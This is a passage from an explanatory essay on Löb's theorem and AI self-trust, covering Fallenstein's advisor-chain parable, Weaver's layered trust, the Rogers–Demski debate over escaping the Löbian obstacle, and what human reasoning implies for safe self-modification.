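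But suppose the prover displays every statement it trusts in this extended sense, without showing how many layers of "it is provable that" were involved. The machine can then prove only that *some* number of layers is enough, and it can't act on that. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky at first saw this as a defect, because the machine still doesn't trust a system that reasons just as it does.

Fallenstein then told a parable to explain why the machine might be right. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem, and a listener asks for the proof. She says that she heard it from her thesis advisor, who uses the same standards of proof as she does and states only what she has proved. The advisor's proof is that she heard it from her own advisor. In the story, human history has no beginning, and the chain of advisors goes back forever. Each of them verified that the previous one was reliable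 and counts this as a proof, and nobody has ever proved the theorem in any other way.

The advisors reason in a system like T, which contains reflection for itself, and they could establish 0 = 1 just as easily. Fallenstein concluded that any satisfactory form of trust must prevent people or machines from passing the responsibility back indefinitely. Something has to decrease along the chain, so that it ends with someone who did the work. In Weaver's scheme, the number of layers decreases. A prover that accepts a lemma because another prover displayed it with the number 1,584 must display it with at least 1,585, so anyone who follows the chain back will reach the original proof after finitely many steps.

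Real chains of advisors have a first member, but people can create the same problem by relying on each other in a circle. For example, two mathematicians might each accept a result because the other vouches for it. Formal systems can't do this safely either, since two consistent systems can't each prove the other consistent.

People protect themselves by treating testimony as less than certain. One commenter on the parable said that trust should weaken with each link in the chain, and that someone should occasionally ask for the proof. If each link is independently 99 per cent reliable, then after twenty links a mathematician can be about 82 per cent confident that the report is accurate. As the chain gets longer, her confidence falls towards zero, which is the right attitude to a theorem that nobody has proved. She has to know roughly how long the chain is, just as Weaver's machine has to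 know the number of layers.

### Rogers's attempt to escape the obstacle

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust. A formal system is only a set of symbols and rules. For an agent to use the system in the world, something has to connect the symbols with objects and facts, and whether the system's theorems are true depends on this connection. Rogers gives the example of a chess program whose rules leave out castling. Its deductions may follow those rules perfectly and still be wrong about real games.

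Rogers concludes that no agent can establish the soundness of its reasoning by reasoning alone, and compares this with David Hume's problem of how anyone can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Every agent that acts on its conclusions must simply believe that L is sound. This belief isn't an axiom of L, and the agent can revise it if its predictions fail. But as long as the agent believes L is sound, it should accept a proof in L from any source, so it can build a second agent to search for proofs in L and rely on the ones it finds.

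Abram Demski objected in the comments that the agent can now trust agents that use only L, but not agents that share its belief that L is sound. Like PA⁺, it still can't trust an exact copy of itself.

Rogers replied that the agent doesn't use the belief in its deductions, only when it applies a finished deduction to the world. On this view, the second agent needn't share the belief and only has to produce valid proofs in L. Demski asked how the belief changes what the agent does if it doesn't enter into the agent's reasoning. He compared it to a talisman that the agent keeps in its back pocket.

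They also disagreed about what trust is. Rogers thought that any definition of trust under which agents fail to trust themselves must be a bad one. Demski took trust to mean relying on another agent for critical tasks, which involves the agent's decisions as well as its proofs. Rogers thought that whether an agent will act properly on its proofs was an important but separate question. Much later, Demski wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, although he still hadn't understood Rogers's approach.

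Rogers is right that an agent can act on proofs without first proving that its system is sound. Mathematicians do this whenever they use a theorem. But the comparison with Hume makes Löb's theorem seem less specific than it is. The chess program's system is unsound, whereas Löb's theorem also applies to sound systems, such as PA with its ordinary meaning.

The proposal also works better for one delegation than for a series. Suppose agent A builds B to find proofs in L. A believes that L is sound, so it can rely on B's proofs. Then suppose B has to decide whether to build C. Like A, B will rely on its own belief that L is sound, so its argument for building C won't be a proof in L. A's belief covers only proofs in L, so A has no assurance in advance that B will decide well. A can forbid B to use such arguments, but then B can't do everything that A does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem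 was about this kind of series.

### What the human case supports

Fallenstein guessed that she and Steinhardt disagreed because he thought human reasoning made it likely that some similar kind of reasoning avoids Löb's theorem and is safe enough for radical self-modification, even if human reasoning itself isn't safe enough. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought such a method was possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it, since AI researchers probably wouldn't do so by accident.

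People are good evidence that a machine could make plans that depend on its later reasoning, learn from its record where that reasoning is reliable, and have others check important results, all without proving that its reasoning is sound. This is weaker than what Steinhardt hoped for. The machine would sometimes be wrong, so it would need to work where mistakes are rare enough or easy enough to correct. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the machine doesn't rely on a proof that all its conclusions are true.

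People are not evidence that a machine can prove that the exact system it uses will only ever prove true statements. No person has proved this about their own reasoning, and a consistent machine that meets the conditions of Löb's theorem can't prove it about its own system. We also can't tell from human experience whether reasoning without such a proof can reach an error rate of one in 100 billion per rewrite, so a designer who needs that rate would need other grounds for expecting it.
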